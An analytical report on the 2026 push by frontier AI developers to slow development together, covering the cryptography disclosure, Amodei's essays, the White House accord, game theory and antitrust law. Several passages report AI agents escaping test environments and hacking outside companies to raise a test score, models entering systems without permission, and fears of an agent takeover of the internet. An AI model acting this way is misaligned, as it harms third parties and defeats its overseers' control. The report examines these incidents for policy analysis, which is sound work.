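### The joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI have also coordinated without a formal body. In December 2026 they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards, to the first half of 2027.

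Either company could have made the weaknesses public on its own, so their coordination gave other organisations time to replace vulnerable systems. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades in response to the companies' disclosures. At the White House meeting on December 3, the task force and the accord's six companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

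The two companies acted together in deciding what the public would learn. They withheld the details, so outside researchers could not check their reassurance. Governments could check it, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was genuine and saw no immediate threat.

The episode is weak evidence that the companies could coordinate on harder matters, because neither had much to gain by publishing an attack on systems that its own customers use. A company that broke a shared slowdown, by contrast, could gain a lead over its rivals.

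## The 2026 proposal to slow AI development together

On one Saturday in September 2026, the heads of four rival developers publicly agreed that frontier AI development should slow down. President Trump rejected the idea within two days, and the White House accord the companies signed later that month set no limit on the speed of development.

### The staff statement

Calls for a slowdown had been growing since early summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. The agents had hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

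By the end of July, employees of several developers had published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

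An early copy of the list, which akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on July 28. Anthropic employed 47% of them, OpenAI 29%, Google 17% and Meta 5%. The total later reached 1,386. The signatories spoke for themselves, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. One signatory commented that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

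### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a much more direct demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He acknowledged that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

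He said he had not supported a slowdown when campaigners called for a pause in 2023 because he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By 2026 researchers had models that could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so they could study these problems directly. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

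1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside specialists much the same access as its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
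3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step could be more or less ambitious, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

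The replies came the same day, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. About an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that "the details need working through". The timeline includes no reply from Meta.

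Of the three replies, only Altman's contained a specific promise. He called the embedded evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). None of the replies included a speed, a date or a model that the company would hold back.

The executives did all this in public, so no secret deal is needed to explain it. One company announced a policy, and a rival copied part of it within hours. Chatbot subscribers still sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement.

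### Trump's rejection

When reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked President Trump about the proposal, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

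Trump's main objection was strategic. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes him as seeing AI as a contest with China and light regulation as the way to win it. Congress was too divided to act without him, so Amodei's second step lacked the government support that Amodei thought it needed.

The third step made little more progress. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused such cooperation despite progress at his summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. The White House had, however, taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

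### The White House accord

Trump did want the companies to take responsibility for safety themselves, which was the purpose of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI). On September 29, Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

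The accord sets out four layers of control and audit:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
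4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The concern about models breaking into other systems came from recent events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing.

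The accord is voluntary, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Most of it consists of promises that each company can keep without the others. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes text that makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Their joint commitment is to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices.

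The accord covers part of Amodei's plan. It requires outside evaluators, but an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the third layer, whereas Amodei wanted people working inside the company all the time. The accord also commits the companies to work on common standards, but it omits his proposed limits on the rate of progress.

### The second essay

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. He proposed that a law on frontier AI should have five elements:

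1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. They must accept embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must also govern the overall pace of frontier development.

The first three would make a developer's conduct easier to check, while the last two would restrict what it can build. If a government set those limits, rivals would not have to negotiate them with each other.

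Amodei still rejected a complete stop. He called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's call in June for a way to pause, unless Anthropic wants the world to be able to pause in an emergency but doesn't think one has arrived.

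### Who promised what

All five developers below also signed the White House accord.

| Developer | Did or promised alone | Supported if others joined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; first voluntary steps towards the five principles | Common limits on the rate of progress |
| OpenAI | A pause in frontier training; embedded evaluators, after Anthropic | A voluntary safety pause with rivals |
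| Google | Nothing specific in Hassabis's reply | The direction of Amodei's essay |
| SpaceXAI | Nothing specific in Musk's reply | Amodei's position, without details |
| Meta | No reply in Berkowitz's timeline | No known position on a joint slowdown |

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of a joint pause at a staff meeting shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. He later told staff about three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. No public agreement on pace had followed by early December.

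The developers have made the most progress on their promises about evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in its November post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask these evaluators to delay publication, which would make the evaluators less useful for enforcing a shared slowdown.

### Whether development slowed

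The best evidence of a slowdown comes from OpenAI and predates Amodei's essay. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acted alone, in response to its own accident.

OpenAI kept selling new products. By September 11 it had launched GPT-6 Astra, which was so popular that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in order to save computing capacity. A company short of capacity has a commercial reason to train less, so OpenAI's motives for slowing down may have been mixed.

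Releases are an unreliable measure of whether a company has slowed development, because it can sell finished models while training their successors more slowly. The unreleased models behind December's cryptography findings show that OpenAI and Anthropic were still developing stronger models, though possibly more slowly than they otherwise would have.

Even a successful slowdown would be hard to see from outside. Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast" under his plan. If AI research doubled in speed when it would have tripled without restraint, the companies would have slowed down substantially while still setting new records every month. To detect this, an outsider would need to know what the companies had planned to train. Embedded evaluators might learn this, but the public would not. There is no public evidence so far that the developers have slowed down together.

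### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. These invented payoffs combine profit with the developer's own interest in avoiding an accident, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

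If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used in July to describe the developers' situation.

An agreement solves the problem if it makes racing expensive enough. Suppose each developer accepts a penalty p for racing. Slowing becomes the better choice, whatever the other developer does, if p is greater than 1. If outsiders detect a breach only with probability q, the condition becomes

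$$q\,p > 1$$

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2. This explains why Amodei put embedded evaluators first. Without them, the chance of detection would be low, and even a harsh penalty might not deter anyone.

Repeated dealings could also sustain restraint without an agreement, as they can sustain high prices. With these payoffs, if a breach leads both developers to race forever, restraint requires a discount factor of at least 1/3. If cheating instead puts a developer permanently ahead, so that it gets 4 in every period, no discount factor is high enough.

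Amodei relies partly on a different incentive, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If a reputation for caution adds r to a developer's payoff whenever it slows, slowing alone becomes worthwhile once r exceeds 1. Amodei considers this effect strong, but it evidently isn't strong enough for the largest sacrifices, since he still needs rivals and governments to join him in limiting the pace.

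The prisoner's dilemma may also be too pessimistic. A developer that races alone could cause an accident that ruins it too. If this risk lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, each developer would rather slow down as long as the other does. Both racing is still stable, because neither wants to slow down alone. With these payoffs, a developer should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same.

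Public statements matter much more in this second game. If Altman prefers to slow down when Anthropic does, the exchange of posts on September 12 could help both companies trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would welcome its rival's promise to slow down and then race anyway. The executives' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are playing, and outsiders can't observe those beliefs directly.

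OpenAI's 2018 charter promised a different solution. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leader that trusted this promise could slow down without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and keeping the promise would leave one fewer independent developer. Altman's September 2026 offer to match Anthropic's evaluators is a much smaller concession than the charter's promise.

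### The same table for a cartel

Now suppose A and B are oil producers choosing whether to restrict output (the equivalent of slowing) or expand it (the equivalent of racing). If both restrict output, the price stays high and each gets 3. If only one does, the other sells more oil at a good price and gets 4. If both expand, the price falls and each gets 1. The payoffs are the same as before, so the producers also need an agreement, a way to detect cheating, and a punishment for it.

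A slowdown in AI could also restrict output, since customers would wait longer for better models while developers kept selling the old ones. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which either a sincere safety advocate or a cartel organiser could say.

The table covers only the two companies, but a safety agreement can differ from a cartel in its effect on everyone else. Suppose the public loses 4 from a slowdown through delayed products and higher prices. If the slowdown also prevents accidents that would have done 10 in harm to the public, the public gains 6 overall. If the danger was small and the accidents would have done only 1 in harm, the public loses 3, even though the companies behave exactly as they did in the first case.

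Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so a year's delay might result in many deaths. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on how likely and how harmful the accidents would be. The developers have the best information about this, but they have a financial interest in the answer, which is a good reason to let independent evaluators publish what they find.

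The terms of an agreement would also help distinguish the two. A safety agreement might limit the training of models with dangerous capabilities and require the companies to use the extra time for specified research. It would not need to set prices, divide customers or delay products that evaluators already considered safe.

### Critics and replies

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, thought the executives might be acting out of self-interest. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit (Berkowitz).

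Slowing down alone is a poor test of sincerity, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a developer that truly feared an accident might refuse to do it. But Sacks is right to look for actions that involve sacrifice. OpenAI's pause in training is some evidence of sincerity, as is its decision to delay going public, which Altman attributed to safety work. Basu reports, though, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, which made the delay less of a sacrifice. Altman has also said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, which makes it harder for the company to blame the law if it does little.

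Trump's claim that the warnings are exaggerated is hard to settle. The break-ins at outside companies were real, but Amodei fears a takeover of the internet, which would go well beyond them. His argument depends on models becoming much more capable before developers learn to control them, and people can reasonably disagree about how likely that is.

The objection about China is stronger. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. If Goldstein and Salib's six-month estimate for followers applies to China, a slowdown among democracies alone could not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The lead might last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, or if export controls keep them short of chips. Otherwise the plan needs an agreement with China, which Trump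 has resisted.

Other critics want much stricter limits. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a mandatory pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. These critics think that letting companies set their own pace leaves them with too much power. Berkowitz suggests that slowing down voluntarily may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

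In a longer statement, Altman warned against both losing control of AI and concentrating it among a few organisations (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). A slowdown could reduce the risk of losing control but worsen the concentration, particularly if the leading developers decided among themselves how fast everyone else could develop AI.

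## What antitrust law forbids and allows

Chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies six days after the companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown. To win, the subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement. American antitrust law punishes rivals that agree to hold back, but it mostly allows each to hold back independently, even when customers lose just as much.

### Why parallel conduct is lawful

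Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, each of which requires at least two parties. A developer that slows its research without agreeing with others to do so does not break section 1, even if four rivals slow down for similar reasons. Section 2 covers monopolisation, but American courts have generally refused to treat an oligopoly as a shared monopoly.

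In 1962, the law professor Donald Turner gave the usual justification for allowing parallel conduct. If it were illegal, a court would have to order each company to ignore how its rivals will react, and no sensible business can do that.

The leading modern case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone customers accused the large regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct new competitors. The Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement. Parallel conduct was not enough, because each company had its own reasons to behave that way. The customers' case failed even though they quoted one chief executive as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might bring in quick money "but that doesn't make it right".

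Courts therefore look for further evidence, known as "plus factors", such as private communications, a motive to conspire, and conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. In *Twombly* the Court suggested that complex, unprecedented price changes by several competitors at once could be enough if nothing else explained them. By that reasoning, a simultaneous halt in frontier training would be much more suspicious than matching token prices, because a developer that stops alone falls behind.

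Rivals can form an agreement without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent identical letters to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices. Each letter listed all eight recipients, so every distributor knew what the others had received, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy, ruling it sufficient that the distributors knew the plan required joint action and took part in it.

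### Public statements as invitations to collude

Proposing an illegal agreement to a rival can break the law even if the rival refuses. In 1982 the president of American Airlines phoned the president of Braniff and suggested that both airlines raise fares by 20%. Braniff's president refused and gave the government a recording. Section 1 did not apply without an agreement, but an appeals court let the government pursue American for attempted monopolisation because the two airlines together dominated their shared hub.

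The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also use section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, which had only one rival in publishing newspaper coupon inserts. On a public earnings call, Valassis's chief executive had said the company would stop fighting for market share, watch how the rival responded, and resume the price war if the rival didn't stop too.

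*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. Like Valassis, Anthropic publicly offered restraint if its rivals did the same. But Valassis had no evident reason to tell investors so much about its bidding plans, whereas Anthropic was contributing to a public debate about safety and calling for new institutions. Companies also have a right to campaign together for new laws. The FTC's invitation cases have mostly ended in settlements, so courts have rarely tested the theory behind them. Customers can't sue under that theory, because only the FTC can enforce section 5.

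### Outright bans and the rule of reason

Courts judge an agreement between competitors in one of two main ways. They treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning that they condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Price fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output usually fall into this category. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. This takes three steps:

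1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendant shows that it also has a benefit for competition.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Plaintiffs rarely get past the first step, as the Supreme Court noted in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), so the choice between the two approaches often decides the case.

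Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Courts sometimes decline to apply the *per se* rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar, or when an industry can't exist without some joint rules. Sports leagues are the standard example of such an industry, since teams have to agree on how to play. AI developers can sell their products without agreeing on how fast to develop them, so to avoid the *per se* rule they would have to argue that their arrangement is unfamiliar.

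The risk also depends on the design of the pause. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead assesses four versions:

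| Version | What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when any party's model fails | High, possibly illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with one auditor, and pauses if its own or a rival's model fails | Intermediate |
| Legal requirement | They pause because a law or regulation requires it | None |

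The auditor version doesn't remove the problem, because a failed test at one company still stops work at another. More generally, Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to hold if the developers make firm commitments, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defectors, but these steps also help prove that an agreement exists. Evaluators whose reports made a shared slowdown enforceable could therefore also become witnesses in a case against it.

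The promise in OpenAI's charter to help a rival that is close to building AGI has a similar problem. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it would help the rival under a case-by-case agreement, and Felstead thinks that agreement might violate section 1.

### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the economy, and a court could not make an exception for an industry that considered it dangerous.

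Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making almost the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to them, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't their customers. But people who cross a badly designed bridge aren't the engineer's customers either. The main difference is scale, and it is hard to predict how much weight a judge would give it.

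Developers can defend an agreement on safety grounds more easily when it helps customers choose between products. If developers use a common test for dangerous capabilities, for example, a hospital can compare their models and buy the safer one. Courts generally judge such joint standards under the rule of reason, considering whether the process was open and fair and whether the standard restricts competition more than it needs to. A standard for measuring a risk is therefore much easier to defend than an agreement to release nothing until an agreed date.

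A developer may avoid even a defensible agreement because losing a lawsuit would be expensive. Successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to 50 million people for a year, their losses would total $600 million and the damages would be $1.8 billion. Each company in a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, and under federal law it can't make the others pay a share.

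### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

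Their main evidence is the exchange of September 12, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Dario Amodei's essay. They also cite the July staff statement, which described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing its own work for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

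To recover damages under section 1, they need to prove three things:

To prove an agreement, the plaintiffs can cite the executives' public replies to one another, evidence of a kind that the *Twombly* customers lacked. They can argue that Amodei's essay, like the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, was an invitation that every rival knew the others had received. But the distributors in that case then did what the letter demanded. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, but he may have meant only that he shared an opinion. His one specific promise, to accept embedded evaluators, does not limit output. Amodei also wrote that coordination would need government help, which suggests that he didn't think he had a deal.

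The staff statement is weaker evidence because it was a request to a government by people speaking for themselves. However, its remark about competitive pressure helps show a motive.

Private evidence could be much more damaging. If the case gets far enough that the companies must hand over documents, the plaintiffs will want to know whether anyone made a commitment, either in the talks about a standards body or on the pacing proposals Altman described to his staff.

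Plaintiffs must show that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. If they prove an agreement to slow development, they have a good argument that it was an illegal limit on output, and *Professional Engineers* would make it difficult to defend the agreement on safety grounds. If they prove only an agreement to admit evaluators or write standards, the rule of reason would probably apply, and they would have to show harm to competition.

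The plaintiffs would have to show an injury, but they sued six days after the essay, when they could hardly have lost much. The companies have kept releasing models since then. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) appeared alongside news that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, but OpenAI had a reason unrelated to the alleged agreement, because its agents had again escaped a test environment. Calculating damages would require estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. An injunction would be easier to obtain, since it requires only a threatened injury.

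On the public evidence, the agreement and the injury both look hard to prove. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December, when the case was less than three months old.

### The exemption debate

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The government would not have to take part in the talks. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin work without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Both could be right, because Altman was talking about showing the public that OpenAI's own work is safe, which a company can do alone, while Amodei also wanted common limits on the rate of progress.

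Officials suspected the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes far beyond permission to discuss safety. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

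Two senators had already proposed one. In July 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that share information and help each other with certain serious AI risks, including biological and cyber weapons, theft by hostile states, and loss of human control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, as long as the companies notified the Justice Department first.

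The bill has several safeguards. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct had another purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an arrangement that would probably increase the risks overall.

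The bill's safeguards on joint delays are weaker than they first appear. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. Rival developers could therefore agree to hold back a technology without the public knowing. The bill's statement that it does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts applies only to information sharing. A court would probably still reject a price-fixing scheme presented as a safety delay, because the scheme would fail the purpose test. Still, Congress could easily extend that statement to cover delays.

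Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues for the bill, which its two writers helped shape. It focuses on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped reduce the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He said antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it.

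His testimony is good evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation, though he represents companies that would benefit from an exemption. It is weaker evidence that the cooperation would be illegal. Sharing the details of suspicious accounts resembles exchanging warnings about hackers, which the antitrust agencies have long said is generally lawful. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models without any exemption. Just Security has a stronger argument about joint limits on release. If several companies have similar models, one company can't prevent distillation by restricting access to its own, because Chinese developers can copy another's. But an agreement to restrict access to all of them might count as a limit on output.

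Senator Banks's office (2026) published Google's endorsement of the bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. Most of the answers in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, though at least one expert was open to an exemption. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that regulators should not weigh safety against lost competition, because *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and because doing so would invite exceptions for many other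 social goals.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse", but they accept that safety talks need a structure until Washington provides better leadership. Trade associations commonly have a lawyer attend each meeting and keep the discussion to a written agenda, and they have an independent body collect sensitive data so that members see only totals. These precautions would work well for talks about testing methods, but they can't make an agreement to limit output lawful.

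### Tools short of an exemption

Existing law could give developers some protection. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

| Tool | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it intends to sue | Customers and states can still sue |
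| Collaboration guidelines | The federal agencies explain what they consider lawful | Customers and states can still sue |
| Joint research law | Rule of reason, and no tripling of damages | Excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products |
| Standards law | The same protections for a standards body | Does not protect the companies taking part |
| Section 708 agreement | A defence against antitrust claims, including private ones | Needs the president's support |

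A business review letter is the most direct way to find out what the Justice Department thinks of a plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days, and they could do the same for AI. A letter records only the department's present intention, however. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided asking because an unclear answer would leave them worse off.

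General guidelines would help companies that don't want to submit a specific plan. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024 and were revising them by mid-2026. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), several experts asked for a return of "safe harbours", conditions under which the agencies would not normally object. One old safe harbour covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three comparable independent efforts remained. A project involving all the leading American developers would fail the first and could pass the second only if enough Chinese developers counted as comparable. Felstead therefore proposes a separate safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least a statement that the rule of reason applies.

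The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, it also limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses. The Act could cover jointly designed safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. It also requires a contract, which may be impractical for researchers who need to warn each other quickly. Felstead would amend it to allow safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. He also supports an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law on cyber threats. Even that law needs periodic renewal. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* that banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress in November 2026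 to extend the law's protections through 2035.

Congress extended the joint research law to standards bodies in 2004, but only to those with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would have to meet those conditions to qualify. Even then, the law would protect SAFA but not the companies behind it.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection. It lets the president work with companies on voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence if someone later sues them over actions the agreement covers. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Most of the Act lapses if Congress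 doesn't renew it, but section 708 is permanent. The government used it for medical supplies in 2020 and for nuclear fuel in 2025. It could in principle cover a slowdown, but President Trump has rejected the idea.

Informal government approval does not replace these procedures. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to support petrol prices partly by arguing that federal officials had known about it and gone along. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to get approval and they had not used it. The White House has encouraged AI developers to agree on safety standards among themselves, and under the September accord they meet regularly to do so. Neither the encouragement nor the accord would protect them if those meetings produced an agreement to limit output.

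### European law

European Union law also bans anticompetitive agreements, expressly including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings progress that consumers share in, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market. The Commission's 2023 guidelines apply this approach to sustainability agreements and offer a safe harbour for some common standards, which must be open to all and leave companies free to exceed them. It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. A shared pause would probably fall outside the safe harbour anyway, because it would substantially reduce customers' choice and involve companies with a large combined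 market share.

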